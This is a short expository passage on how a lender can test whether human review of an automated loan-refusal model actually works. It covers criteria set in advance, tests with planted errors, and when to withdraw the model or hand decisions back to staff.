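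A lender should decide in advance what results would make it change its review process. If reviewers reverse wrong refusals hardly more often than sound ones, they can't tell the two apart, and the lender should stop presenting the review as a safeguard. The same applies if the review widens the gap between groups and planted files confirm that reviewers treat the groups differently. The lender can first give reviewers more time, better information or a clearer standard, and then repeat the test. Ending a failed review does not entitle the lender to let the model refuse people unsupervised. The lender could return the decisions to staff who work without the model, or use the model only to approve applications.

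The lender should withdraw the model if so many refusals need correcting that the reviewers are in effect doing the model's job, or if its accuracy depends on a ground that the lender is not allowed to use. It should also withdraw the model if nobody can obtain a faithful explanation of its refusals, or if the harm is done before a reviewer can act. If the planted-error tests stop because managers dislike the results, the regulator should assume that the review has stopped working.
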